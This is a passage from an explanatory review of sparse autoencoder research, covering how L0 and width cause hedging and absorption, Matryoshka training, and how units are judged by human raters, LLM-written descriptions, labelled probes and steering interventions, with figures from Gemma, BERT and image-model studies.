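Setting L0 too low early in training can also leave units mixed even after L0 is corrected. An autoencoder whose L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to the correct value of 11 still had many mixed units at the end, whereas one whose L0 started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the true directions.

Since mixed units share components, their dictionary vectors should overlap more than those of correct units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose comparing autoencoders with different L0 values by the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary vectors. On the data with 50 attributes, this average was lowest at the true L0. It was also lowest near the true L0 when they represented the 50 attributes in 40 dimensions, which forced the attributes' directions to overlap.

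*Sparse but Wrong* then trained autoencoders with 32,768 units on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, while many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The paper therefore claims that most autoencoders in use are too sparse, but the evidence is indirect. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap was nearly constant over a wide range of L0, so it could be used to rule out very low values of L0 but not to identify the best one. A language model might also represent related attributes in overlapping directions, in which case the dictionary with the least overlap might not be the true one.

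### Too few units

Even with a suitable L0, a layer may have fewer units than there are attributes. This is probably normal for language models, since even very wide autoencoders seem to miss some attributes. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, reduced the problem to a single unit and two perpendicular attributes, A and B, both of strength 1. Attribute A was the more frequent, so the unit should ideally have represented A and ignored B. The outcome depended on how the two occurred together:

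| Occurrence of B | Direction the unit learned |
|---|---|
| Independent of A | A |
| Only with A, in 20% of the inputs that contain A | A plus about a quarter as much of B |
| In 20% of inputs with A and 10% of inputs without A | A plus some B with a weak L1 penalty, A alone with a stronger one |
| In 10% of inputs with A and 20% of inputs without A | A minus some B, even with a stronger penalty |

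In the independent case, the reconstruction still included B because the decoder's constant vector contained it at a strength of 0.2, its average over all inputs.

Chanin and colleagues call the mixing of A and B hedging, and trace it to the reconstruction error. Suppose that 30% of inputs contain A alone and 10% contain both attributes. A unit that points along A reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, for an average squared error of 0.1. If the unit leans towards B, it does slightly worse on the first group and considerably better on the second. The formula for a TopK layer with one active unit, tan 2φ = 2q/r, also gives the best angle here. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the angle is about 17 degrees, which reduces the error to 0.07. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because B never occurs without A, so the unit fires no more often than before.

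With a second unit, the autoencoder separated A and B correctly in the two cases where they were merely correlated. If B occurs only with A, however, a second unit leads to absorption, in which the unit for A stops firing when B is present. Hedging lowers the reconstruction error and worsens in narrow layers, while absorption lowers the sparsity penalty and worsens in wide ones. For attributes such as "red" and "scarlet", a researcher therefore can't avoid both problems by changing the width alone.

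In a Matryoshka autoencoder, each inner group of units must reconstruct the input on its own, so a general unit in an inner group can't leave gaps for more specific units to fill. This discourages absorption, but an inner group is in effect a narrow autoencoder and is prone to hedging. On artificial data with one general attribute and three specific ones, Chanin and colleagues multiplied the inner group's loss by 0.25. Hedging then added about as much of the specific attributes to the general unit's encoder weights as absorption subtracted, leaving them almost correct. They also found that a single multiplier can't always balance the two effects for every attribute.

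Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 units to trained autoencoders and continuing training on 250 million tokens. For comparison, they trained unaltered copies on the same tokens. If an old unit had been covering part of an attribute that now had its own unit, its dictionary vector should lose that part, and so differ from its counterpart in the copy along the new unit's direction. On Gemma 2 2B, the old vectors differed more along the new units' directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in layers of up to 4,096 units than in wider ones, but it was still present at 65,536 units, the greatest width tested. In a separate trial with one added unit, the new unit fired on style sheets in web page code. The old unit that lost the most of the new direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

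## What people and models see when they inspect the units

For photographs and language models, researchers can't calculate recovery as they do with artificial data. Instead, they look at what makes each unit fire and judge whether those inputs have something in common. People used to do this by eye, but recent layers have too many units for people to examine, so language models now do much of it.

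### Edge detectors in photographs

For Ng's autoencoder, with 100 units for 100 pixels, anyone can calculate the image to which a unit responds most strongly. A sigmoid unit's output rises with its weighted sum, and brighter pixels can make that sum as large as one likes. Ng therefore considers only images whose squared pixel values add up to at most 1. Among these, the best image has pixel values in proportion to the unit's encoder weights:

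xⱼ = wⱼ / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀₀²)

Here wⱼ is the unit's weight for pixel j. With two pixels and weights of 3 and 4, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a weighted sum of 5, while (1, 0) gives 3. The best image is therefore a rescaled picture of the encoder weights. Ng displayed all 100 of these pictures, which showed edges at different positions and angles.

Olshausen and Field obtained a similar result in 1996 with sparse coding. Their dictionary vectors for natural images each covered a small area and had a particular orientation and level of detail. Simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to similar patterns. Biologists had described these cells decades earlier, so they didn't tailor the description to the dictionary vectors. The likeness supports the idea that the visual cortex uses a sparse code. It doesn't show that edges are the attributes that generate photographs,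 since a photograph depicts objects, and an edge is often just where one object hides another.

The edges also depend partly on how researchers prepare the images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so Ng first whitened the patches, which makes neighbouring pixels less correlated. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods, including k-means, a simple clustering method. On whitened patches, the k-means centres were sharply localised edges, very similar to the features the autoencoder had learned. Edge detectors are therefore weak evidence for sparse autoencoders in particular.

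Coates and colleagues also tested how useful the units were for recognising objects. They trained layers of 1,600 units on colour patches of 6 by 6 pixels, an expansion factor of about 15, and gave the activations to a simple classifier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the sparse autoencoder reached 73.4% accuracy. Ordinary k-means, with one active centre per patch, reached 68.6%, and the softer version, with about half the centres active, reached 77.9%, so greater sparsity did not improve recognition on this collection. On another collection, NORB, all three methods scored between 96.9% and 97.0%. Every method did better with more units.

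### A unit for faces

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues looked for units that respond to whole objects. They trained a network on unlabelled 200-by-200-pixel frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos.

The network was far more elaborate than a plain sparse autoencoder, with nine layers made up of three rounds of filtering, pooling and contrast normalisation. Each filtering unit in the first round received input from only an 18-by-18-pixel region. Each pooling unit took the square root of the sum of the squared outputs of a few neighbouring filtering units, so its output changed little when a pattern shifted slightly. Normalisation then evened out differences in local contrast. The sparsity penalty applied to the pooled outputs, so it favoured few active groups of filtering units rather than few active individual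 units.

Le and colleagues tested every unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit they tried 20 activation thresholds for separating faces from other images and kept the most accurate one.

| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5% |
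| Best of 100,000 training patches used as a filter | 74.0% |
| Best unit without contrast normalisation | 78.5% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

The best unit made about half as many errors as always answering "no face". Its accuracy is slightly inflated because Le and colleagues chose both the unit and its threshold on the test images, but they chose the baselines in the same way. The drop to 72.5% shows that the unit depended on faces in the training data. Le and colleagues also searched for the input that activated the unit most strongly, and the result looked like a face. Other units in the network identified cat faces with about 75% accuracy and human bodies with about 77%.

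K-means did not match the network this time, reaching only 72.5% on faces, although it used images shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because depth, pooling and local connections could all have contributed. It also covers only the best unit for each category, so it doesn't show how specialised a typical unit was.

### Human ratings of units and neurons

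Researchers inspect texts instead of pictures when units are trained on a language model's activity. Bricken and colleagues had a layer of 4,096 units, and first set aside 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million.

One of the remaining units responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit fired. The unit missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", but another unit fired there. No single neuron matched the unit. The neuron whose activity correlated most strongly with it responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

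Bricken and colleagues chose this unit and a few others because simple rules can identify the texts involved. To judge more typical units, one of them rated a sample of 162 units and neurons without being told which were which. The rater used a 14-point rubric to score their confidence in a description, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the unit or neuron made more likely to come next.

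The median score was 12 for units and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not suggest what the neuron responded to. Later studies have found neurons easier to interpret, but the gap between units and neurons in this model is large. The main weakness is that a single rater, who was also an author, gave all the scores, and nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed.

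Bricken and colleagues avoided the common mistake of looking only at the examples that activate a unit most strongly. They divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals, drew examples from all of them, and scored each interval separately. Strong activations fitted the descriptions better than weak ones. For the Arabic unit, 98% of tokens were in Arabic script when its activation was above 5, but only 25% were when it was barely active.

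Bricken and colleagues suggest that a unit may point in slightly the wrong direction. Suppose a unit's encoder weights point 10 degrees away from attribute A, towards a perpendicular attribute B, and its constant is zero. If both attributes have strength 1, the unit outputs 0.98 for A alone and 0.17 for B alone. Inputs with only B would fall into the second-lowest of the 11 intervals. The strongest examples would all contain A, so someone who looked only at those would think the unit monosemantic.

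### Patterns that change with the dataset

Strong examples can also mislead because they come from a particular collection of texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Each collection alone would have suggested a clear but different description of the neuron.

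Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 14% of sets drawn at random, so the patterns were real. However, an average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text, and random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in its activation space, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be similar. In another collection, a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the same direction.

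The experiment did not include autoencoder units, which are inactive on most text and might be less prone to this illusion. But the ten examples that most strongly activate a sparse unit could still share a topic merely because they come from the same part of the activity space. It is therefore sensible to require, as Bricken and colleagues do, that a description hold on diverse data.

### Descriptions written by language models

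Inspecting units by hand became impractical when researchers moved to large commercial models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, the subject of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. At one minute per unit, one person would need more than 130 years of full-time work to examine the 16 million units in Gao and colleagues' autoencoder for GPT-4.

Researchers use language models to write and test descriptions of hidden units, following a procedure that OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023. A language model receives passages of text with the unit's activation on each token and describes what the unit responds to. A language model given only that description then predicts the unit's activations on new passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

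Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude for both steps. For each unit or neuron, Claude predicted activations on 60 passages of nine tokens. Half came from across the range of activation and the rest were random. The scores were significantly higher for units than for neurons, which agrees with the human ratings. In a second test, Claude used the descriptions to judge whether a unit or neuron would make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for units and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

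The result depends on which passages the test contains. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on legal prose, 3 on recipes and 0 on everything else, but its description mentions only legal prose, so the predictions are 10 for legal texts and 0 for all others. If the test combines the unit's strongest examples with a few random texts, it will rarely include a recipe, and the correlation will usually be 1. If legal texts, recipes and other texts each make up a third of the test, the Pearson correlation is still 0.96. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and which Bricken and colleagues used, falls to 0.87. All of these scores are high, even though the description omits one of the two kinds of text the unit responds to.

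A description can be too broad. Suppose a unit fires only on contracts but is described as firing on "legal prose". If 1% of texts are legal, five random texts will include no legal prose about 95% of the time, so the test will have no statute or court judgment on which the description would fail. Even a description that fits every text can pass if the unit fires on nearly every token, because a test that checks only whether the unit fires would contain almost no counterexamples. High scores are also weak evidence that training found the right units, since units with random weights can score about as well.

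### Polysemanticity among the most active units

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. About 90% of random 1,000-token samples contain neither. On those samples, a description that mentions only Socrates would appear perfectly accurate, because it correctly predicts that the unit never fires.

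Their alternative test uses three examples, one each from the low, middle and high parts of a unit's range of activation. A language model is given the unit's description and has to order the examples by activation. Guessing succeeds one time in six. In the example with legal prose and recipes, a model using the incomplete description could put the legal text first but would have to guess the order of a recipe and an unrelated text, so it would get the full order right only half the time. Zhang and Wang checked the method on 80 artificial units by swapping the high and middle activations in each description. Their test scored the correct description higher for all 80 units. The older method of predicting activation levels did so for 67, and tests that asked only whether a unit fires did so for at most 22.

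They then tested more than 28,000 units from over 600 autoencoders, grouping them by dominance. A unit's dominance is its average share of the total activation in its layer:

dominance of unit i = average over inputs of |fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

The quarter of units with the highest dominance scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Zhang and Wang conclude that averages over all units hide polysemanticity among the units that contribute most. The difference in scores is small and varies with the type of autoencoder. In TopK autoencoders, the most dominant units scored 59.2% and the other three quarters about 64%, while the difference was not significant in JumpReLU and gated autoencoders. Perhaps more important, the language model put more than a third of the sets in the wrong order even among the less dominant units, although some of those errors may be its own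 rather than faults in the descriptions.

Inspecting units one by one can also hide relationships between them. In a TopK autoencoder for a small language model, Zhang and Wang found one unit that fired on "the" and another that fired on possessive words such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. The two units' dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. The units seem to represent separate attributes when described by their inputs, but they add similar vectors to the reconstruction, which Zhang and Wang call sharding.

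### Scores for image units

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts automated description to autoencoders trained on the activity of image models. The method divides each image into patches, and a captioning model describes each patch. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a unit, and writes a description of the unit. It then predicts the unit's activation on each patch of ten more images, five that strongly activate the unit and five random ones. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, so this version can have the same problems with narrow and broad descriptions.

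Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score with several established measures, including reconstruction error, sparsity and the overlap between dictionary vectors. These measures did not correlate with each other or with the score. Good reconstruction and few active units therefore do not guarantee that people can understand the units.

One established measure does not use descriptions. It treats a unit as monosemantic if the images that activate it are similar according to a separate image model. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the result depends heavily on the choice of that model. The average cosine similarity between two images is 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, so scores based on CLIP were higher for every autoencoder they tested.

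Filus and Pokuciński instead compare images by the autoencoder units that they activate. The similarity of two images is the number of units that both activate, divided by the number that at least one activates. If each image activates ten units and they share six, the similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43. A unit's score is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate it. One unit that responded to a mix of animals, textures, boats and food scored only 0.05, although the older measure gave it a relatively high score of about 0.3.

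However, this score can penalise a unit for being general. A unit that fired on everything red and nothing else would respond to red cars, apples and flags. These images have little in common besides colour, so they would share few other active units and the score would be low. A unit that fired only on one breed of dog would score much higher. The score therefore measures how alike a unit's images are overall, rather than whether they share one attribute.

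### Tests with human observers

Larger studies with people can check these automatic scores. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 people to compare neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with directions that a dictionary method had learned from the same layers. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that hardly activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the nine that strongly activated it, so guessing would be right half the time.

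| Experiment | Learned directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, with matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, with matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

In the first experiment, if the nine strong examples showed fish and the nine weak ones showed monkeys, a participant could reject a monkey without knowing what the neuron responded to. For the matched experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose weak examples from the same categories as the strong ones or from related categories. The advantage of the learned directions on ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, although the researchers' inspection of the trials suggested that the matching had only partly solved the problem.

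Colin and colleagues learned their directions with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than a sparse autoencoder. This method approximates activity as a sum of directions, using no negative numbers. For each neuron, they learned just ten directions from the 300 images that activated it most, and tested the one that was most often the strongest. The experiment supports looking for directions other than single neurons, but it provides little evidence about overcomplete layers.

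*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a second study by the same group (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues), did use sparse autoencoders, with an expansion factor of 10. It found another problem with the forced choice between two images. When the researchers replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of a neuron's range, participants should have had to guess, but they still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53% for another image model, presumably by ruling out the image that resembled the weak examples.

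The second study therefore used a harder task. Participants saw images that activated a unit, with the relevant areas highlighted, and then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the unit to respond. In other trials, they described the unit in their own words, and an image model measured how well the description matched the relevant parts of the images. The analysis covered 377 people and units from six image models. On the clicking task, where random clicks would average 50, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a model trained on labelled images. People could locate what many units responded to, but the study did not test them on neurons for comparison, and it excluded units that fired on most images.

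Participants also rated their confidence in their descriptions from 1 to 5. They were most confident about the DINOv2 units, with an average of 3.68, even though these units scored lowest for clicking and second-lowest for description.

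## Tests with labelled attributes and interventions on units

Looking at the inputs that activate a unit can reveal responses that its description leaves out. It is much less useful for finding inputs that have the described attribute but do not activate the unit, because these never appear among the examples. To count both kinds of error, researchers need inputs already labelled as having the attribute or not.

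### Misses and false alarms

In a labelled test, researchers collect inputs with and without an attribute, such as legal and non-legal texts. They use part of the collection to find the unit whose activation best separates the two groups, and the rest to measure that unit's precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs activating the unit that have the attribute, and recall is the share of inputs with the attribute that activate the unit.

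Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are legal, and a unit fires on 80 texts, 72 of them legal. Its precision is 72/80, or 0.90, and its recall is 72/100, or 0.72. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.80. A unit that fired on every text would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 score would be 0.18.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested units on the first letter of a word, an attribute that is never ambiguous. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished one, and recorded the model's activity at the word whose letter it had to give. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 units. For each letter, the researchers also trained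 a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of the activity vector. They then tested the unit whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's. Choosing units by how well they predicted the letter gave nearly the same results.

The units did not match the probes in any of the autoencoders. Units tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and low precision and high recall when it was high. Average F1 scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the language model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 differed between letters, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available.

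### Absorption

One unit in the third layer seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the language model could identify its first letter. A unit that responds to variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main unit's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

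Chanin and colleagues checked whether the language model relied on this contribution. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" unit had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S direction from that unit's dictionary vector beforehand, zeroing the unit no longer had a significant effect. The "short" unit had therefore absorbed the information that the word begins with S.

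The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement, as it did for "red" and "scarlet". Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and w the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles to each other. The activity for "short" is s + w, while that for any other word beginning with S contains s without w. Without absorption, the two units have the dictionary vectors s and w. With absorption, the specific unit has the dictionary vector s + w. The general unit has the encoder weights s − w, so its weighted sum is 1 for s and 0 for s + w.

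| Input | Separate units | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Another word with S | One active, L1 = 1 | One active, L1 = 1 |
| "short" | Two active, L1 = 2 | One active, L1 = 1 |

The reconstruction error is zero in all four cases. The extra S component in the specific unit never causes an error, because "short" always begins with S and the activity w never occurs alone.

Training can also reach full absorption gradually. Chanin and colleagues describe intermediate solutions by a number δ between 0 and 1, where the general unit has the encoder weights s − δw and the specific unit has the dictionary vector w + δs. If "short" has frequency q and other words with S have frequency r, the average L1 penalty is

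r + q(2 − δ)

which falls steadily as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. This proof allows the specific unit's dictionary vector to grow longer, which would lower an L1 penalty by itself. If its length is fixed at one, the factor 2 − δ becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls all the way, from 2 to about 1.41, so the incentive remains.

Chanin and colleagues tested an autoencoder with four units on artificial data with four perpendicular attributes. One attribute was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the attributes were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer attributes appeared only with the common one, absorption occurred as the arithmetic predicts, and the other two attributes were unaffected. At these frequencies, full absorption lowers the average penalty for the two related attributes from 0.30 to 0.25, or to 0.27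 if the dictionary vectors have fixed length.

Absorption can be partial. When the strength of the general attribute varied, the specific unit could not represent both attributes exactly, because its dictionary vector combines them in a fixed proportion. The general unit fired weakly to correct the error. With both attributes at strength 1, its activation was 0.22 instead of 1, and it did not fire when the general attribute's strength fell to 0.75. Even when the specific attribute occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general unit's activation on joint inputs was only 0.67. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, also developed absorption. It limits the number of active units, so using one unit for two attributes leaves another free to represent other attributes.

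To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that a probe classified correctly but the main units for the letter missed. They counted a miss as absorption only if removing one other unit had a clearly dominant effect on the model's answer and that unit's dictionary vector had some similarity to the probe. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 and TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser layers. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several units share the general attribute. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. After that, the model has already moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing a unit at the word has little effect.

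The same arithmetic applies to any attribute with more specific forms. For example, a unit that appears to detect deceptive behaviour could miss one kind of deception that has its own unit, even though the examples that activate the general unit all fit its description.

### Matryoshka training

The nested groups of a Matryoshka autoencoder discourage absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last being the full width. If x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ units alone, the reconstruction loss is

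‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch of training data.

Suppose the general unit for S is in the smallest group and the unit for "short" is outside it. On the word "short", the small group can't represent w, so its squared error is at least 1. If the general unit has a gap there, the group can't represent s either, and the error rises to 2. The full layer would reconstruct the word perfectly in both cases, so the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder doesn't penalise the gap. The small group's penalty disappears if both units first appear in the same group, because no smaller group then contains the general unit without the specific one.

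*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared Matryoshka with six other designs, using more than 200 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. On Gemma, Matryoshka had the least absorption at the usual values of L0. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 units, absorption grew in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka. Matryoshka's reconstruction was somewhat worse than that of TopK and BatchTopK, and it often lost its advantage above an L0 of about 200.

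Matryoshka also did best on a labelled test of single units and on three intervention tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later found two of those intervention tests unreliable but did not examine the absorption measure, so the improvement in absorption is the better-supported result. Matryoshka still doesn't make every unit match an attribute, because the inner groups are prone to hedging and, as Martin-Linares and Ling note, units within a group can still be redundant or represent combinations of attributes.

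### How well single units predict labels

Chanin evaluated a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 units on 113 labelled datasets. The best single unit for each dataset classified 76% of inputs correctly on average, and a classifier using the best five units reached 80%. On the older version of the test, with five datasets, the figures were 72% and 85%. Single units thus carry much information about many labelled attributes, but they are seldom close to perfect detectors.

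Small differences between autoencoders on such tests mean little. When Chanin repeated the older single-unit test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, the scores varied so much that a difference of less than 3.5 percentage points between two autoencoders could be noise. With 113 datasets, that threshold was 0.4 points. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times each, and a different variant scored highest on the older test in each round.

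A layer can also score well without accurately recovering the true directions, because a few inexact units together can detect an attribute that none of them matches. Chanin trained layers of 4,096 units on artificial data with 16,384 known attributes. Layers whose dictionary vectors were closer to the true directions tended to do better on the single-unit test, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But when a classifier could use 16 units, almost every layer detected individual attributes with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between the learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

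### Comparison with trained classifiers

A researcher who has labels can train a classifier directly on the activity vector instead of searching for a unit. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with classifiers trained on autoencoder units, using 113 datasets and mainly Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence implies another. For the autoencoder, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 units whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They applied logistic regression and four other standard methods to the activity vector.

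The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random input with the attribute than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In the main comparison, a simulated user chose whichever method had done best on validation data, first with only the standard methods available and then with the unit-based classifiers added. If the units had an advantage on some datasets, adding these classifiers should have raised the average AUC on new data.

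| Condition | Range | Effect of using units |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly lower average, with units chosen for 14 of 113 datasets |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 | No meaningful average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% with the attribute | No meaningful average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of labels flipped | No average improvement over logistic regression |
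| Altered test inputs | 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected units to help most in the harder conditions. A classifier trained on few examples can easily learn an accidental pattern in a long activity vector, and units that represented real attributes should have limited the patterns it could learn.

The share of datasets on which the unit-based classifiers won depended on how strong the competing methods were. It was 2.2% when both kinds of classifier used only the last token of each text, and 19.6% when the unit-based classifiers used each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could also use the whole text, through a classifier that learned which tokens to attend to. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for units on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues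 suggest that this dataset may have been one of the exceptions, or that the competing method was too weak.

The best unit for recognising the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the same text in French. The AUC fell because the unit responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the texts that had activated it but too broad for the unit's behaviour.

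Units may match attributes even when a classifier outperforms them. The classifier is fitted to the labels and can use the whole activity vector, including information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The labels may also describe something that the language model represents as several attributes. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true attributes might offer only a mild advantage. Still, the results are evidence against relying on units as detectors when labels are available.

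### Changing a unit's activation

Labelled tests concern the conditions under which a unit fires. Interventions test what its dictionary vector does inside the language model. If a researcher sets unit i to a chosen value a and adds back the original reconstruction error, so that nothing else changes, the altered activity is

x′ = x + (a − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

Setting a unit's activation to zero removes the unit, and setting it to a high value on every input steers the model towards whatever the unit's dictionary vector promotes.

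Barez and colleagues propose three questions for experiments that intervene on a unit. The first is whether removing the unit removes the attribute from the model's responses. A unit can fail this test if another unit carries the same information. The second is whether activating the unit alone is enough to produce the attribute. A unit can fail here if it represents only part of the attribute. The third is whether the effect stays confined to that attribute. A unit can fail this test if its dictionary vector includes other attributes.

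Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B give the wrong first letter for a word. They set the unit for the correct letter to zero and raised the unit for a random letter to its average activation on words with that letter. With the best autoencoders, doing this in layers 7 to 9 often shifted the model's answer towards the new letter. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since setting a unit to zero has no effect if it was already inactive.

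Karvonen and colleagues included a test of whether an intervention changes only one attribute. The language model reads a sentence about Paris, and the researchers replace the activations of selected units with those for Tokyo. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended attribute and success at preserving the others. Chanin measured about 0.71 for a Gemma Scope autoencoder, while Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a method that used labels to learn its own directions. The autoencoder result also depends partly on labels, because the researchers used 7,000 examples to select which units to change.

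The two tests that Chanin found unreliable both remove units. In one, a classifier learns to recognise professions from biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. The researchers remove the units most associated with gender and measure how much the bias falls. The other test removes units associated with one class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. On artificial data, the bias test gave a perfect autoencoder, built from the true attributes, a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on the class test fell during training whenever the researchers removed 50 or more units. An intervention can therefore have a measurable effect without reliably measuring how well the units match attributes.

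A successful intervention shows little about what makes a unit fire. The encoder weights affect the formula only through the unit's current activation. If that activation is zero, raising it to 10 adds 10dᵢ to the activity, whatever the encoder weights are. The unit for S could therefore make the model answer "S" for the word "table" and still fail to fire on "short". Steering provides evidence about the dictionary vector, but finding the inputs a unit misses still requires a labelled test.

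### AxBench and DeepMind's change of priorities

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared steering a language model through units with simpler methods. One was prompting, or asking for the attribute in words. Another used the difference in means, a direction found by averaging the model's activity on texts with the attribute and subtracting the average on texts without it. Chanin reports that steering through units worked less well than either method.

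The units' loss to prompting matters mainly in practice, because prompting changes the text rather than the activity. Their loss to the difference in means is more relevant to what they have learned, because both methods push the activity in a fixed direction and the better direction came from simple averages. The difference in means can also mix attributes. If the legal texts in a sample are more formal than the others, it will contain formality as well as legal prose. A unit that stood for legal prose alone should avoid this problem, but the units still performed worse.

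In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published unfavourable results, in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. According to Chanin, the results on a safety-relevant detection task agreed with those of AxBench and of Kantamneni and colleagues. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda, who worked on the update, had helped to develop the gated and JumpReLU autoencoders. The evidence is not entirely independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on Kantamneni and colleagues' study of 113 datasets.

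DeepMind gave the method a lower priority but did not abandon it. In 2025 the company released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 language models, and its researchers have continued to look for uses in which units provide something that a trained classifier does not.

### Finding attributes that nobody has labelled

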